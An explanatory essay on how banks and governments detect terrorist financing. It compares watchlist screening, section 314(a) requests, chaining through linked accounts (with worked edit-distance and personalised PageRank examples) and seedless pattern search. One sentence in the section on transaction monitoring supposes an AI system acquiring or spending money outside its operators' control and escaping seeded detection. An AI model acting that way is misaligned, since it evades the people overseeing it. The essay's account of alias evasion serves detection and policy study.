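# Watchlist-seeded versus seedless detection in counter-terrorist financing

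## What is the difference between searching for a known name and searching for suspicious behaviour?

Terrorist financing is the raising, moving and spending of money for terrorism. It includes two activities that look quite different to a bank. One is paying for the rent, food, travel and training of a small cell that will carry out an attack. The other is raising funds for an organisation such as al-Qaeda or Hamas, often through a charity that does real relief work and diverts part of what it collects. The 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa cost an estimated $10,000 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost $400,000 to $500,000, according to *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of a 2004 study by the 9/11 Commission's staff. Benevolence International Foundation, an Illinois charity that the US government designated as a terrorist supporter in 2002,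 took in more than $15 million between 1995 and 2000. When the staff wrote, it was still unclear whether any of that money had reached al-Qaeda.

Banks look for such money because the law requires it. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments require a bank to report cash transactions above $10,000. The bank must also send a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects that transactions of $5,000 or more involve crime, or when they make no sense for the customer and it can find no reasonable explanation. These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, which is the American financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives and analyses them. Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, and 464 agencies can search the database that holds them.

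The CIA and the intelligence side of the FBI learn about terrorists from informants, surveillance and foreign governments. When this work succeeds, it produces a name. Some names go on the Treasury's public list of people with whom Americans may not do business. The police send others to banks in confidential requests.

### What banks can see and what governments can see

Congress built the reporting system to catch money launderers, and relying on banks makes sense for that purpose. Drug trafficking produces large amounts of cash, which traffickers must turn into something easier to use, and only a bank sees them do it. The bank knows what its customer claims to do for a living, so it can notice when the account activity doesn't match. A large cash deposit is ordinary for Wal-Mart but very odd for someone whose only reported income is a Social Security cheque. Laundering also takes large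 transactions, so the bank can safely ignore many small ones.

Terrorist money gives a bank much less suspicious behaviour to detect. The September 11 hijackers opened US accounts in their real names, received wires of between $5,000 and $70,000, and withdrew the money in small amounts, as foreign students do. No bank filed a SAR on them, and the 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that even with hindsight none should have. The government, however, had grounds to suspect that two of the men, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, worked for al-Qaeda and had entered the country. Both banked under their own names, but a bank could not have discovered what the government knew about them by examining their accounts.

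Fund-raising poses a similar problem. A charity that wires donations to Chechnya or Kashmir may be feeding refugees or paying fighters, and the wires look the same. An informant or a wiretap might show which it is doing. Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, the full study that includes the chapter, concluded that financial institutions have the information and expertise to detect money laundering but not terrorist financing. It therefore argued that a bank helps most by keeping accurate records of who its customers are and answering quickly when the government asks about one of them.

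This argument is about who is in a position to hold the decisive fact, and it does not show that governments usually hold it. Roth and colleagues judged American intelligence on terrorist finance before the September 11 attacks to be "episodic, insufficient, and often inaccurate". They also found that most such intelligence does not identify particular financiers or accounts precisely enough to act on. They studied al-Qaeda and did not systematically investigate other groups.

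### Starting with a person or starting with a pattern

Seeded detection starts from a seed, which is a name, account, address or digital wallet that belongs to a specific suspect. The searcher matches records against the seed or follows links outward from it. Seedless detection looks for suspicious behaviour without starting from a particular person or account.

The distinction is older than these terms. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, separated "subject-based" from "pattern-based" analysis, building on earlier writing about counter-terrorism data. Subject-based analysis traces links from known people or things to others. Pattern-based analysis uses statistical probabilities to search large data sets for predicates, a police term for facts that justify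 a closer look.

They illustrated subject-based search with an invented case. An informant in Europe reports that a man visited Afghanistan in June 2001. Business records in Texas show that he later trained as a scuba diver, and data on a computer captured in Pakistan show that al-Qaeda wants divers to mine cruise ships. Together these facts justify an investigation, and they are connected through a man whom somebody had already named. A pattern-based search would have to start from the diving lessons, or from some combination of purchases and travel, and look for people who fit.

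In 2007 Congress wrote much the same distinction into law. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000ee–3* requires federal agencies to report their "data mining" to Congress. The definition covers only pattern-based searches for signs of terrorism or crime, and excludes any search that uses a specific individual's identifiers, or inputs associated with a specific person or group, to retrieve records. Under this wording, a search for everyone who shares an address with a suspect is not data mining, even if it turns up many strangers. The Department of Homeland Security's privacy office had reasoned similarly in 2006. According to the National Academies, it left Secure Flight, a programme for matching airline passengers against government records, out of its survey of data mining because such searches start from a known name.

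Kim Taipale, the head of a research centre on technology and security policy, thought the distinction was exaggerated. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the US Senate that largely replied to Jonas and Harper, Taipale (2007) called the two methods "just two ends of spectrum". The testimony gives the example of searching for travellers who share a frequent-flyer number with a known suspect. A computer may first have to find every account that several people share, which is a search for a pattern. It can then check those accounts for a connection to terrorism, such as a phone number that suspects have used before.

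Taipale is right about how real systems run, but the distinction still holds. Without the phone number, the computer would return a list of people who share accounts, most of them presumably relatives or colleagues. Taipale concedes that such sharing "may or may not be suspicious alone". The phone number is the seed that turns this list into a lead. Even a mixed system can be tested by asking whether the search would have picked out this person if the authorities had never heard of them or of anyone connected with them.

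### How much each method needs to know

Matching against a watchlist requires the most prior knowledge. The government has already decided who the suspect is and published a name, usually with other identifying details, so the bank only has to determine whether the suspect is a customer.

A police request also starts from an identity, but the suspect need not be on any public list. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators can have FinCEN ask thousands of financial institutions whether they have dealt with a person whom credible evidence ties to terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN counted 1,065 such requests in fiscal 2025, of which 58 concerned terrorism. Investigators may know very little about a suspect's money even when they know the suspect well. An agent told the 9/11 Commission's staff that in one early terrorism investigation, investigators had found two bank accounts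 by ordinary means and the 314(a) procedure turned up 19 more.

Chaining starts from a known suspect's records and follows shared addresses, cards or payments to people the searcher need not know about. On August 27, 2001, Nawaf al-Hazmi used his debit card to buy plane tickets for himself and his brother Salem, another of the hijackers. Anyone following that card would have found Salem, even without having heard of him. The search would still have been seeded, because it started from Nawaf.

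Indicators drawn from past cases let a bank search without a particular person in mind. After the attacks, the FBI reviewed the hijackers' transactions and listed what stood out: they came to the bank in groups, gave their occupation as student, spent heavily on flight schools and airfares, and received wires from the United Arab Emirates. The list is based on known people, but a bank uses it to find others who behave similarly. Official guidance often takes this form. A 2025 FinCEN advisory on the Islamic State describes funding by extortion, kidnapping for ransom, crowdfunding and fraudulent humanitarian appeals. Institutions that recognise these methods in an account are to quote a set code in their suspicious activity reports.

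A model trained on past cases replaces the analyst's list with a pattern that a computer works out. Its training set must contain many records correctly labelled as cases of interest or not. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) gives airport baggage as a favourable example, because passengers frequently pack forbidden items, often by accident, and an inspector can open the bag to check. Terrorism supplies very few labelled cases, all of them attacks that have already happened. This method too relies on information about earlier people, and it needs many of them, but has no information about the person the model is supposed to find.

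Pure anomaly search flags an account whose activity departs from its own history or from that of comparable customers, without using knowledge of any terrorist, past or present. Jonas and Harper described it as a fallback for searchers who have no patterns to work from. The National Research Council committee was certain that subject-based methods would be very useful where investigators had a person or event to start from. It expected minimal benefits from pattern-based methods where they had neither such a starting point nor a training set.

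A bank's transaction monitoring, the routine checking of account activity for anything suspicious, can combine indicators, models and anomaly rules. These methods are attractive because seeded search cannot find someone with no link to anybody on file. *Data Mining and Internet Profiling*, a law-review article, traces governments' interest in pattern-based search to terrorists who blended into the societies they attacked. An AI system that acquired or spent money outside its operators' control could be especially hard to find with seeded search, since it might have no earlier identity, associates or intelligence file.

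### What it would mean for most successes to start with a name

All this suggests that most early successes against terrorist money may begin with a known name. Testing this requires first defining "early" and "success".

In this field, a "proactive" search can mean one made before an attack or one that a bank made without prompting. FinCEN's analysts conflated the two meanings in the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group's *The SAR Activity Review* (2005). They defined proactive reporting as acting in advance, but contrasted it with "reactive" reporting, in which a bank files because of information from the police, the news or some other outside source. In their example of proactive reporting, a bank filed on seven people with Middle Eastern names who had allegedly run up credit cards to the limit, made payments that bounced, and spent the limit again before the bank caught up. Nobody had prompted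 the bank, but the reports described a fraud already under way and no impending attack. If a bank had reported al-Mihdhar's account in August 2001 because the FBI asked about him, the report would have come before the attack, but FinCEN would have called it reactive.

As for "success", the claim comes in three versions:

- Most terrorism-related reports begin with a known name.
- Most hits begin with a known name, a hit being an alert or report that evidence of terrorism later bears out.
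- Most cases in which money gave investigators their first lead begin with a known name.

The number of reports a method produces is easily mistaken for evidence of how many hits it produces. Suppose banks file 1,000 reports, 200 prompted by a name and 800 on their own initiative. If one in 20 of the prompted reports proves right, and one in 400 of the others, then ten of the twelve hits began with a name, even though four in five reports did not. That split between reports is plausible, since FinCEN classed about 80 percent of the terrorism-related reports that banks and similar institutions filed in 2003–04 as proactive. With other success rates, most hits could equally come from reports that began without a name. A tally of reports doesn't include success rates, so it can't show which method produces more hits.

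The number of reports is an unreliable measure of suspicious behaviour. William Fox, then FinCEN's director, complained in a Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group publication about "defensive filings", which institutions submit to protect themselves from regulators whether or not the conduct is suspicious. Casinos had classified cases as terrorist financing because the suspects had Arabic-sounding names.

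A report can also turn out to concern a real criminal without having started the case. The clearest figures come from outside terrorism. According to FinCEN, 88.6 percent of the cases opened by Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing associated with the main subject, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations originated from a filing. For the FBI's international terrorism programme, the same publication reports only that 15.1 percent of active investigations had links to SARs or cash reports. That figure doesn't show how many of the investigations began with a report.

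Financial records can supply the first lead even in a case that begins with a known name. A list match can show the police that a wanted person has an account in their city, or chaining can lead them from a suspect's card to someone they had never heard of. The claim about first leads does not cover the many cases in which an informant or a wiretap came first and bank records filled in the rest. Those cases may produce many hits, nearly all of them beginning with a name, but they are little evidence of what happens when the first lead comes from the bank.

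One FBI case is hard to classify. According to the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group, the bureau opened an investigation into material support of terrorism because a bank had reported overseas transactions worth millions of dollars. The bank was concerned that the parties carried out the transactions in an unorthodox way and that their businesses had little in common. Nothing in the account suggests that the bank started from a known name. The money went on to scores of recipients around the world, some of them known for or suspected of involvement in terrorism, which the FBI presumably knew from its own files. Suspicious behaviour therefore started the case, although the link to terrorism came from names. The case counts against the claim about first leads, but it can't yet be counted as a hit because the FBI was still investigating the purpose of the payments when it supplied the summary.

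## How does a bank match its customers against a list of suspects?

In the most direct kind of seeded detection, an authority gives a bank a suspect's name, and the bank compares it with the names of its customers and the people they pay. The industry calls this screening. Whether screening finds the suspect depends on how soon the bank receives the name, what other details come with it, and how the bank spelled the customer's name when it opened the account.

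### Public sanctions lists

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations associated with al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and member states must freeze the assets of those listed. Many governments, including the US government, also keep their own lists. A bank that deals with a listed person can face fines or prosecution. Banks therefore screen new customers, recheck existing ones when a list changes, and check the names on payments before sending them.

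The Dutch national terrorism list grew from 36 names in January 2016 to 121 people and three organisations in August 2017, according to DutchNews' *Six women, three men added to Dutch terror list; bank accounts frozen* (2017). The government linked the latest nine additions to possible terrorist offences in Iraq and Syria. These nine people lost access to their bank accounts and could no longer claim social security benefits or student loans. Wesseling and de Goede (2018), in *Beleid Bestrijding Terrorismefinanciering*, a study of Dutch policy on terrorist financing, call this a severe sanction for people who may not be suspects under criminal law.

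Sanctions lists are better at cutting off a known person's money than at finding a cell preparing an attack. The 9/11 Commission's staff reported a general view that listing is too cumbersome to help detect terrorist operatives. A government has to assemble a case it can defend in public, and publication warns the suspect to stop using the account. But the growth of the Dutch list suggests that a government can move faster when it wants to.

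Dutch agencies also used lists to find new information. They compared financial transactions with the national list and with a separate list of 424 people who had left, or might leave, to join the fighting in Syria. This was part of a project of the Financial Expertise Centre, a partnership of public bodies. By November 2016 the project had classed 179 people and 43 legal entities as subjects of terrorist-financing concern and started 19 interventions, 13 of them under criminal law. Matching produced only some of the project's leads, as Wesseling and de Goede note, so these totals overstate what the lists achieved on their own.

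### From a name to an alert

Matching is difficult because the same name can be spelled in several ways. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so one first name can appear in Latin letters as Mohamed, Muhammad or Mohammed, depending on who writes it down. Bank staff may also shorten a long name or reorder its parts. A bank that searched only for exact matches would miss many of the people it was looking for.

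Screening software starts by cleaning both the customer's name and the name on the list. It puts them in lower case, strips out accents, hyphens and titles, and uses fixed rules to convert other scripts into Latin letters. Some programs also replace common variants of a name with one standard spelling.

The software then scores how similar the two names are. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. It can be converted into a score out of 100:

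similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance ÷ number of letters in the longer name)

Other measures compare how names sound or give extra weight to their first letters, and a program may combine several. The bank chooses a threshold, and any pair of names that scores at or above it produces an alert. An employee then compares the customer's date of birth, passport number, address and other details with those on the list.

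Suppose a watchlist contains Mohamed Atta, one of the leaders of the September 11 plot, and the bank has recorded him as Muhammad Ata. Four edits turn the first spelling into the second: change *o* to *u*, add an *m*, change *e* to *a*, and drop a *t*. Both spellings have 11 letters, so the score is 100 × (1 − 4 ÷ 11), or about 64. The bank also has two innocent customers called Mohamed Attia and Mohamed Ali.

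| Customer | Score with spellings as recorded | Score if the software treats Muhammad and Mohamed as the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Muhammad Ata (the suspect) | 64 | 91 |
| Mohamed Attia (innocent) | 92 | 92 |
| Mohamed Ali (innocent) | 73 | 73 |

With the spellings as recorded, both innocent men's names match the listed name more closely than the suspect's own does. To catch him, the bank would have to set its threshold at 64 or lower and accept an alert on every customer named Mohamed Ali. Standardising the first name removes most of the problem, because the two spellings of the suspect's name then differ by a single letter.

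The bank still has to choose a threshold. At 95 it gets no false matches from this group but misses the suspect. At 90 it flags him but also gets an alert on Attia. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds an alert on Ali with no benefit in this example, although the bank might need a threshold that low if someone there had misspelled the suspect's surname more badly.

No threshold can separate people who have the same name. An official at a major financial institution told the 9/11 Commission's staff that there were 85 Mohamed Attas in New York City. All of them would score 100, so a bank would need other details to tell them apart. If their births were spread evenly over 50 years, an average of fewer than two would have been born each year. A full date of birth would usually leave just one man, and a correct passport number should remove any remaining doubt.

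This works only if the investigators have those details and the bank has recorded them correctly. When some of the September 11 hijackers opened their accounts, bank employees entered a date of birth or a visa control number in the Social Security number field. The hijackers had not tried to deceive anyone about this, but the mistake made the field useless for matching.

### Confidential requests under section 314(a)

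Investigators can send a name to banks without publishing a case against the suspect. In the United States they do this through section 314(a) requests, once the investigating agency has certified that its evidence is credible. According to a fact sheet on the programme (FinCEN, 2025), every two weeks FinCEN posts approved requests on a secure website, with names, addresses and as many other identifying details as it can supply. Each institution searches for accounts that the person held during the past 12 months, and for transactions outside any account during the past six months. It has two weeks to report a match, and doesn't reply if it finds nothing.

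The Treasury can demand faster answers in an emergency, and by 2004 it had sometimes required them within two days. But some institutions could search their records only by hand, and an official at one midsize regional bank told the 9/11 Commission's staff that answering a request meant emailing 28 people. Sending a name to thousands of companies also risks leaks. In a New York terrorism case in March 2003, the *New York Post* called the suspects to ask why the FBI was making the request.

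The search now covers 12,726 institutions, and an average request names about five people, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions* (2025), a filing to renew the programme. A typical request therefore leads to more than 60,000 searches, each through an institution's entire records. If one search in 1,000 turned up a namesake, bank staff across the country would have about 64 people to rule out.

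Banks complain about this. Six of the eight organisations that sent FinCEN comments on section 314(a) asked it to reduce false matches by including more identifying details. One suggested that investigators should have to supply the same details that banks must collect from their customers. FinCEN left its estimate of the workload unchanged, at an average of four minutes per name, because it believes that most searches produce either no match or a clear one. Three years earlier, it had responded to similar complaints by raising the estimate to 32 minutes. The exchange produced no usable rate of false matches, so it is hard to say who is right.

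Terrorism has made up a much smaller share of requests since the programme's first year. Between February and October 20, 2003, FinCEN sent out 167 requests for 11 federal agencies, 60 of them about terrorism, according to BankersOnline's *USA PATRIOT Act 314(a) Progress Report*, which reprints FinCEN's account. By June 23, 2026, the total since the programme began was 9,091, including 940 on terrorism, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). The total had reached 9,403 by mid-September, but ABA Banking Journal's summary of that count doesn't give a separate figure for terrorism.

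| Period | Terrorism requests | Money-laundering requests | Terrorism share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to October 20, 2003 | 60 | 107 | 36% |
| September 2, 2025, to June 23, 2026 | 54 | 912 | 6% |
| All requests to June 23, 2026 | 940 | 8,151 | 10% |

The first two periods are similar in length and in number of terrorism requests. Terrorism's share fell because investigators now use the system far more often for money laundering. Part of that growth may be because FinCEN opened the programme to state, local and some foreign agencies in 2010.

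### What a match tells investigators

The 167 requests in 2003 named 962 people and organisations and drew 6,987 responses. Of these, 6,397 were positive, including 2,136 in terrorism cases, and 338 were inconclusive. A positive response means only that an institution believes it has dealt with the person or organisation named. Someone with accounts at ten banks can produce ten positive responses, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

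FinCEN's *Information Sharing Provides Valuable Leads for Law Enforcement* (2003), the press release that announced these totals, rightly calls the responses leads. Investigators still need a subpoena or other legal authority to see the transactions. A response becomes a hit only if the customer is the person investigators had in mind and evidence later shows a connection to terrorism.

FinCEN asked agencies what they had done with the answers to their requests from the first quarter, and about 60 percent replied. As of September 2003, they had located 586 new accounts and 24 new transactions, served 216 grand jury subpoenas, carried out 11 search warrants and arrested two people. These figures combine terrorism with money laundering. A few months is very little time for a financial investigation to lead to an arrest, so the two arrests are a poor measure of how many leads eventually proved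 right. The subpoenas are more informative because they show that investigators often thought the answers were worth pursuing.

The same caution applies to the terrorism investigation in which two known accounts led to 19 more. The agent who described it to the 9/11 Commission's staff said that investigators would never have found the other accounts without section 314(a), and she called the procedure's results "tremendous". The procedure did what it was meant to do, but the staff don't say whether the suspicion behind the investigation proved correct.

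In another case, the FBI received information that potential terrorists had entered the United States. It used its emergency contacts at financial companies to quickly obtain useful data on the suspects' transactions, and the suspects turned out not to be terrorists. The staff counted this as a successful demonstration of the system. It showed that the FBI could follow named people through their transactions, but it was not a success in detecting terrorism, because the original information was wrong and accurate matching could not have corrected it.

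### Asking a few banks to look more closely

In response to a section 314(a) request, a bank checks whether a person is a customer. France's financial intelligence unit, Tracfin, can go further and designate people who pose a serious risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, so that banks watch them. The bank must not tell the customer. Revue Banque's *Droit pénal bancaire* explains that the power would otherwise be ineffective. Tracfin can renew a designation under the implementing rule, French Business Law's *Article R561-36-1*.

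This approach could help with a suspect whose account looks ordinary today but who might later buy a plane ticket or receive money from abroad. Tracfin's *2025 Activité et impact* lists these "vigilance calls" among the unit's powers. Their results are difficult to assess from outside because defence secrecy covers the unit's terrorism investigations, as Tracfin noted in its report for 2024.

The Netherlands has gone further in telling selected banks whom it suspects and why. In 2016 the Dutch financial intelligence unit sent the country's four largest banks a list of suspected jihadists and asked them to check the suspects, their relatives and their associates for unusual transactions, according to NL Times' *Dutch banks asked to help ferret out suspected jihadists* (2016). This let the police obtain bank details that they could otherwise get only in a criminal investigation.

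A dedicated team, the terrorist financing taskforce, followed in June 2017, at first as a one-year pilot. It brought together the police, prosecutors, the financial intelligence unit and the fiscal investigation service with the same four banks and an insurer, Aegon. According to Wesseling and de Goede, the police bring a case to the team and share the names of suspects, and the companies' representatives search their own records. If they find unusual transactions, they report them to the financial intelligence unit, which decides whether to class them as suspicious. By December 2017 the police had brought in eight cases, involving data on 133 people.

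The team follows a "closed box" rule. Its members sign a confidentiality agreement and may not discuss the names with colleagues at their own bank or store them in the bank's systems. This answers an objection that the 9/11 Commission's staff raised to giving bank employees access to classified intelligence. The staff argued that many allegations in intelligence reports are unproven, and that a nervous bank might close an innocent customer's account. Colleagues could also guess why someone had asked for a closer look at that customer.

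The precautions slow the work. When Wesseling and de Goede studied the taskforce, its members could share suspects' details only orally, and the financial intelligence unit could not give the banks further information about people identified during a case. The researchers also asked how the police chose the names and what protected people on the list if the police were wrong.

In its first year the taskforce flagged about 300 unusual transactions, and the authorities classed 64 percent of them as suspicious, according to The National's *Dutch banks work with police to fight terrorism*. For reports that banks make without such coordination, the usual figure was 10 to 20 percent. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual Review 2019* (2023) shows that the taskforce was still running in 2019 and reports good results for that year.

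The comparison probably makes the taskforce look more effective than it is. Authorities class a transaction as suspicious when they can find enough links between the people and organisations involved. A taskforce report already contains such a link, because the search began with a name from the police. An ordinary payment may therefore be more likely to be classed as suspicious when a known suspect makes it. The 64 percent is good evidence that sharing names gives the authorities more reports they consider useful, but it doesn't show what share of those payments were connected to terrorism.

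The examples are more persuasive than the percentage. Maarten Rijssenbeek, the national prosecutor for terrorist financing, told The National that the team had worked out how middlemen used several bank accounts to pay for plane tickets to Syria. He said the banks would not have noticed these transactions without context from the police. A 314(a) request gives the bank a name and identifying details but not that context.

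Other countries have similar partnerships. Wesseling and de Goede mention the UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce as a good example. Rijssenbeek says Dutch authorities and banks exchange more through their taskforce than their counterparts in Britain or Australia do.

### Suspects who use another name

After the September 11 attacks, the FBI set up a section to track terrorists through their finances. Its founder told the 9/11 Commission's staff that in the same circumstances the bureau would now find Khalid al-Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". That is plausible because al-Mihdhar had an account under his own name, but a more careful suspect would be harder to find.

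Similarity scoring fails when a suspect's alias looks nothing like the name the bank has recorded. Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who helped to organise the attacks from abroad, also went by Ammar al-Baluchi. If a bank had recorded him as Abdul Aziz Ali and the FBI had asked for Ammar al-Baluchi, the search would have failed. A threshold low enough to match those two names would match almost any two names. The remedy is to put every known alias on the list, but this only helps with aliases that investigators have discovered. Even then, the match can be harder if the bank has shortened the customer's name.

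A careful bank may spot a crudely forged document when someone opens an account, but it can't be expected to recognise a perfect forgery. The name, date of birth and passport number in its records may then agree with one another and still describe somebody who doesn't exist. More identifying details help only if investigators know at least one of them and the bank has it on record.

A suspect can also use an account that belongs to a friend, a relative or a company. Better spelling rules and more accurate dates of birth don't help here, because the bank may already have the account holder's details right. Middlemen controlled the accounts that paid for the tickets to Syria, so a search for the traveller's name alone could have missed those accounts.

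## How does one known suspect lead to people nobody had listed?

Chaining can uncover middlemen whom a search for the suspect's name would miss. When a middleman buys a plane ticket for a known suspect, the purchase leaves a record that connects the two, and investigators who start from the suspect can ask who paid.

### From two hijackers to five

In the best-known example, the 9/11 Commission's staff worked out afterwards whom the FBI could have found through the bank records of two suspects, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. The US government already suspected the two men before they and three others hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 on September 11, but no such investigation took place.

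Either man would have led to the other, because they shared a bank and were often together when they made transactions. The other three come through Nawaf al-Hazmi:

- Hani Hanjour, the pilot, opened a savings account at the same small New Jersey bank at the same time as al-Hazmi, and both gave the same address.
- Majed Moqed opened an account at another small New Jersey bank on July 9, 2001, again at the same time as al-Hazmi and with the same address.
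- Salem al-Hazmi had the plane ticket that his brother Nawaf bought with a debit card.

The links to Hanjour and Moqed are fairly strong. Thousands of people may share a bank, but few open accounts there at the same time and give the same address.

The staff already knew who the hijackers were, so they could look for connections among 19 names. They don't say how many innocent people the FBI would also have spent time on because they shared an address with al-Hazmi or appeared in his records. Jonas and Harper make a similar argument from a wider set of records, but concede that it is "Monday morning quarterbacking" to suggest that a proper investigation would have caught all 19.

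The reconstruction also assumes that the FBI could have obtained the records in time. The two men went onto a State Department watchlist on August 24, 18 days before the attacks. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. The agent would have had to guess which of thousands of financial institutions to ask, and would probably have started with big banks. Banks usually answered subpoenas slowly and on paper. The founder of the FBI's terrorist-finance section was confident that the bureau could find al-Mihdhar under its later procedures, but thought the chance of doing so before the attacks was extremely low.

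Even the later procedures might have been too slow. If section 314(a) had existed and FinCEN had sent both names to banks on August 24, the last answers would have arrived on September 7 under the ordinary two-week deadline. The FBI would then have had four days to subpoena the records, notice the shared address and find the men. A two-day emergency deadline would have left much more time, but someone would first have had to recognise the emergency.

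Stewart Baker, a former government official, told the Commission that counter-terrorism officers should be able to identify a suspect's known associates within 30 seconds, using shared addresses, phone calls, payments, travel and memberships. The Commission's staff agreed that broad access to financial data would be tremendously useful for finding known suspects, but thought the government was far from having it, because the records were spread across thousands of separate systems and the law did not allow officials to search them freely.

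### Turning links into scores

An investigator can draw the links among five people on paper, but with millions of accounts, a computer has to work out which ones deserve attention. A common approach is to treat each account as a node and each payment or shared detail as a link, place all the suspicion on the known suspect, called the seed, and spread it along the links to other accounts.

One way to spread suspicion from a known suspect, the seed, is a random walk with restarts, also called personalised PageRank because it adapts an algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the seed's account. At each step, the walker has a fixed chance, say 20 percent, of jumping back to the seed. Otherwise the walker follows a randomly chosen link from the current account. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. The jumps back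 keep the walker from drifting across the whole banking system.

Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, a study of money-laundering detection, write this as:

r = (1 − α)Pr + αv

Here r is the list of scores and α is the chance of jumping back. P divides each account's score among the accounts it links to, and v puts all the starting weight on the seed.

In an invented case with six accounts, the seed shares an address with Ana and has bought a plane ticket for Ben, and Ana and Ben opened their accounts together. The seed has also sent money abroad through a remittance shop. Carla and Dan use the same shop but have no other connection to anyone.

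The seed starts with 100 points. In the first round, 20 points return to the seed and the other 80 split equally among its three links, so Ana, Ben and the shop get 26.7 each. In the second round, every account sends 20 percent of its points to the seed and divides the rest among its own links. The seed now has 48.4 points, Ana and Ben have 16 each, Carla and Dan have 7.1 each, and the shop has 5.3. The scores change less with each round and settle at the values in the first column of figures below.

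| Account | Score with six accounts | Score if the shop has 1,000 other customers | Second score divided by the account's number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 38.4 | 31.1 | 10.4 |
| Ana | 17.1 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| Ben | 17.1 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| Remittance shop | 17.9 | 23.0 | 0.02 |
| Carla, Dan or any other customer | 4.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ana and Ben score much higher than Carla and Dan because they link directly to the seed and each also receives points through the other.

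Other methods also spread suspicion, but the choice among them may matter less than it seems. *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches* proves that random walks with restarts and two popular alternatives lead to similar matrix problems. All of them depend on the quality of the links and the seed. If the police had named the wrong person, Ana and Ben would still get 17.1 points each, because the calculation assumes the seed is guilty.

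Tests on financial data tend to concern fraud and money laundering. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) scores insurance claims by their connections to claims already known to be fraudulent, and *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (2024) does something similar with bank accounts. Both combine these connections with other evidence, which is sensible because a link to a known fraud can be innocent.

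Zheng and colleagues used 1.4 million transactions from seven markets to test chaining across institutions that cannot share customer records. One version of the walk used only local information, and another added warnings of suspicious activity that institutions elsewhere had shared without revealing the underlying transactions. The second version found more of the laundering accounts while flagging fewer accounts overall, and sharing information across markets raised precision by 60 percent. This fits the Flight 77 case, in which Moqed and Hanjour had accounts at different banks.

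The result is harder to apply to a terrorist cell. Zheng and colleagues also prove that the walk will pick out much of a hidden group if

s(p_in − p_out) ≥ C√(n × p_max × log n)

where s is the size of the group, n is the number of accounts in the network, and C is a constant. The chance of a link between two members is p_in, the chance for any other pair is p_out, and p_max is the larger of the two. For five people who all have links to one another in a network of a million accounts, the left side is at most 5 and the right side is about 3,700 times C. The theorem doesn't specify C, but it would have to be tiny for the guarantee to cover such a cell. The walk might still find the cell, as it finds Ana and Ben, but the theorem gives no assurance that it will.

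The seeds in this system can come from experts, regulators or another model's predictions. If a model chooses the starting account based on the account's behaviour, the search is seedless, even though the walk that follows is the same.

### Links through shops, landlords and employers

The remittance shop in the example scores slightly higher than Ana and Ben, although it may only have sold a money transfer. A real shop would have many more customers. With 1,000 customers besides the seed, its score rises to 23.0, far above Ana's and Ben's, because the walker keeps returning to it from its customers' accounts.

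Each of the shop's 1,000 customers gets only 0.02 points, because the suspicion attached to the shop is split among them. A cruder rule that flagged everyone within two links of the seed would have flagged them all. But if one customer is collecting money that the seed sends through the shop, he also gets 0.02 points, and investigators would need the shop's own records of who paid whom to find him.

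One remedy for the shop's high score is to divide each account's score by its number of links, which is how the theorem ranks accounts. The shop's score then falls to 0.02, while Ana and Ben keep 6.9 each. This helps an innocent shopkeeper, but it would also push a shopkeeper who knowingly moves money for terrorists far down the list. The theorem assumes that no account has far more links than usual, so its guarantee does not cover networks with large hubs like the shop.

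Employers and landlords cause the same trouble, because an employer may pay hundreds of people and a landlord may collect rent from a whole building. Shared addresses can also mislead. According to Jonas and Harper, two of the September 11 hijackers rented Box 260 at a Mail Boxes Etc. in Delray Beach, Florida. The shared box was a strong link, but a bank that recorded only the street address would have connected the two men with every customer who rented a box there. A simple safeguard is to count how many people share a detail before treating it as a link.

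### Following payments on a blockchain

Cryptocurrency removes much of the delay that would have hampered the search for the hijackers. A blockchain is a public ledger of transfers between addresses, so anyone can follow money from a suspect's address without a subpoena. Levin (2023), a co-founder of the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, told Congress in *Crypto Crime in Context* that this was a departure from a system in which governments relied on reports from financial institutions and slow exchanges with other countries. The ledger doesn't show who controls an address, so investigators still need a seed.

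Analysts call a customer's connection to a suspect wallet "exposure". The British Virgin Islands Financial Investigation Agency's *Terrorist Financing Typology Report* (2026) defines direct exposure as a transfer straight to a wallet on a sanctions or seizure list, or to one publicly associated with a terrorist-financing campaign. Exposure is indirect if the money passes through one or more other wallets or exchanges first.

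Indirect exposure is more ambiguous because the money may have changed owners. In many of the agency's cases, an intermediary wallet forwarded a similar amount almost immediately. The agency took this as a sign that the money still belonged to the same person, who was using the extra wallet to distance the sender from the recipient. Such quick forwarding is a good reason to keep tracing the money. The link to the original sender would be much weaker if a wallet had held the money for months or mixed it with thousands of other deposits.

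Because the ledger is permanent, investigators can also follow a new seed back through old payments. The agency studied reports that cryptocurrency businesses filed between December 2024 and October 2025, but the activity dated back as far as 2018. Part of the delay was because authorities identified some of the wallets only later, through sanctions, seizures or new intelligence. Such late reports can help map a network, but they can't stop the original payments.

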